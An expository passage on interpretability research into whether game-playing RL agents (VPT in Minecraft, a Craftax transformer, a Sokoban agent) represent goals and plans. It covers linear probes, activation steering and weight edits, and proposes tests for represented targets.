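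*MultiSTEVE-1s* reports that several of the known attention heads kept their roles when VPT was trained to follow instructions, which is some evidence that these findings are not peculiar to one agent. How strongly the heads attended to the same meaningful frame varied a lot between the resulting agents and between stages of training. The similar roles are not very surprising, because all of these agents started from a VPT model. An agent trained from scratch might organise its memory differently.

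### A record of progress is not a purpose

An agent following a learned routine could track its progress from the screen with very little memory, because what it sees after finishing each step would prompt the next one.

But people who pursue goals also keep records outside their heads. Someone baking a cake can use a list to see that they have bought the flour and still need eggs. Using a list doesn't make the shopping any less purposeful, and Wearing's amnesia doesn't show that he wanted nothing. But the list doesn't include the reason for buying eggs, and a shopper needs to know they are for a cake to look for a substitute if the shop has none.

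The VPT pickaxe agent also did not need to store its final target in memory. Its training always concerned the same item, so any target it has could be built into the network's weights. Only its progress changes during an episode, so the short memory limits how the agent can track subgoals but is little evidence of whether it has a target.

### Trying to redirect an agent from inside

If a network does represent what it is aiming at, changing that representation should change where the agent goes. Jucys and colleagues tried something like this with VPT. They recorded the activity of an early layer when the agent faced a tree and when it stood in an empty field, then added the difference during play:

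x′ = x + 3(a_tree − a_field).

Here x is the layer's normal activity and the two a's are the recordings. With the difference added, the agent kept punching the air even when no trees were nearby. When the researchers subtracted the difference instead, the agent did not punch a tree right in front of it. They tried multipliers from 1 to 10 and found that 3 worked best. Adding the difference also left the agent unable to do things it could do before.

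If the researchers had given the agent the goal of getting wood, it should have gone to find a tree. It punched the air instead, which suggests that they made it respond as if a tree were already there. This is only weak evidence against an internal goal, because the layer comes just after the image-processing network, where we would expect to find information about what the agent sees.

A preliminary study, *Can We Change the Goals of a Toy RL Agent?*, made a more thorough attempt in Craftax. The researcher trained a transformer with about five million parameters for a billion steps, then looked for its goals with linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained to extract a piece of information from a network's internal activity. The probes predicted the next achievement the agent would unlock, the next item it would gather or craft, and the next square it would interact with.

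The probes were accurate, but so were probes given only the agent's observation, so the agent's internal activity seemed to contain no additional information about its goals. The researcher also tried to direct the agent to other goals by adding the probes' learned patterns to its internal activity, but this didn't work.

The comparison between the probes is weaker evidence against the agent having goals than it appears. In Craftax, the inventory and surroundings often make the best next step obvious, so any competent agent's behaviour is easy to predict from them. A probe has little room to improve on that prediction, even if the agent represents a goal. The failed redirection is stronger evidence, but it could also mean that the agent represents its goals in a form that linear probes can't isolate, or that it divides the game into different subgoals from the ones the researcher chose.

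Changing the weights worked much better. The researcher trained copies of the agent for another 50 million steps each, giving each copy a single new reward, such as one for killing cows, making torches or placing stone on water. Copying the 500 to 50,000 most-changed weights, at most 1% of the total, back into the original agent made it do as well at the new task as the retrained copy. The researcher could usually combine the weights for two tasks, and the agent then pursued both.

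This is impressive control over an agent, and some of the tasks have several steps, such as bringing wood and coal to a crafting table to make a torch. But the original agent could already perform those steps, and training produced the new weights by rewarding the new task directly. The researcher concludes that the agent has "goal-conditioned reflexes", which training can strengthen separately, rather than a general ability to reason towards whatever goal it is given. Such reflexes are close to a collection of learned routines. The evidence fits this reading, although the study did not test whether an altered agent could find a new way to make torches when the usual one failed.

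### What an internal plan looks like

Researchers have found clearer evidence of planning in an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares. Pushing a box into a corner can make the puzzle impossible, so the player has to think ahead. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studied an agent that had learned the game through reinforcement learning and had no separate world model. It used eight-by-eight boards with four boxes.

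Researchers trained probes to predict, for each square, the direction from which the agent would next step onto it and the direction in which it would next push a box off it. Probes that used the agent's internal activity did far better than probes that used only the board. Together, the predictions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The agent sometimes seemed to start with a short route, find that it was blocked and replace it with a longer one. When the researchers made the agent wait five steps before moving, the probes predicted its later moves more accurately, which suggests that it was still improving its plan.

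Bush and colleagues then edited the plans. They built 200 levels in which the agent could walk to the boxes by a short path or a long one, and another 200 in which it could push a box along a short or a long route. The agent normally chose the short one. For each square they wanted to change, they added the pattern w that a probe had learned for a particular direction, or for "never", to the agent's activity g:

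g′ = g + w.

The table shows how often the agent then solved the level by the long route. For comparison, the researchers made the same edits with random patterns of similar size.

| Edited plan | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's path, learned pattern | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Agent's path, random pattern | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Box's route, learned pattern | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
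| Box's route, random pattern | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

The edits also changed the rest of the plan that the probes could read, so the agent seems to have worked out a new route rather than just turning at one square. This is strong evidence that ordinary reinforcement learning can produce an agent that plans. It does not show that VPT plans, because Sokoban gives an agent much more reason to look ahead than VPT's milestone rewards did. Bush and colleagues leave open whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

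Imitation may also teach a network about subgoals. *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning* (2025) describes a six-layer transformer trained on recordings of goal-directed behaviour in a small grid world. The recordings did not state the subgoals, but linear probes could partly read them from the network, with accuracy rising from about 30% to about 50% around the middle layers. VPT learned from broadly similar recordings, so it could have learned to recognise what a player was trying to do. But recognising a player's subgoal to predict the next action is different from having a subgoal, and probing alone cannot show which a network is doing.

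### What would count as a represented target

A convincing test in Minecraft would need a situation where the screen does not determine what the agent will do next. Suppose the VPT pickaxe agent is at a crafting table with enough cobblestone for either a stone pickaxe, which takes three, or a furnace, which takes eight. A tester could train one probe to predict from the network's activity which item the agent will make, and a second probe to predict it from the frames alone. The second probe should receive the last 26 seconds of frames, because the network can draw on that much history. If the first probe did clearly better, the network would be doing more than storing what it had seen.

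The tester would then give the agent only five cobblestones and add the pattern for "furnace". If the agent went back to mine the three more it needed, the edit would have changed what the agent was preparing for. If it tried to make a furnace without them, the edit would only have triggered a habit. The tester would also add random patterns of the same size to measure how often the agent goes mining after any disturbance.

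This would be evidence of a represented subgoal. The final target is harder to find, because a probe needs examples with different targets and the pickaxe agent has only ever had one. STEVE-1 can receive different targets, but finding "planks" in its activity after telling it to make planks would prove little, since the instruction is one of its inputs. Finding "logs" there would be much more significant if the instruction mentioned only planks, the agent had no wood, and no tree had yet come into view. The pattern should be absent when the agent already had logs. STEVE-1 almost never made planks from that instruction alone, so the test would probably fail with the original agent, but a tester could repeat it on any of the 140 later versions that did better.
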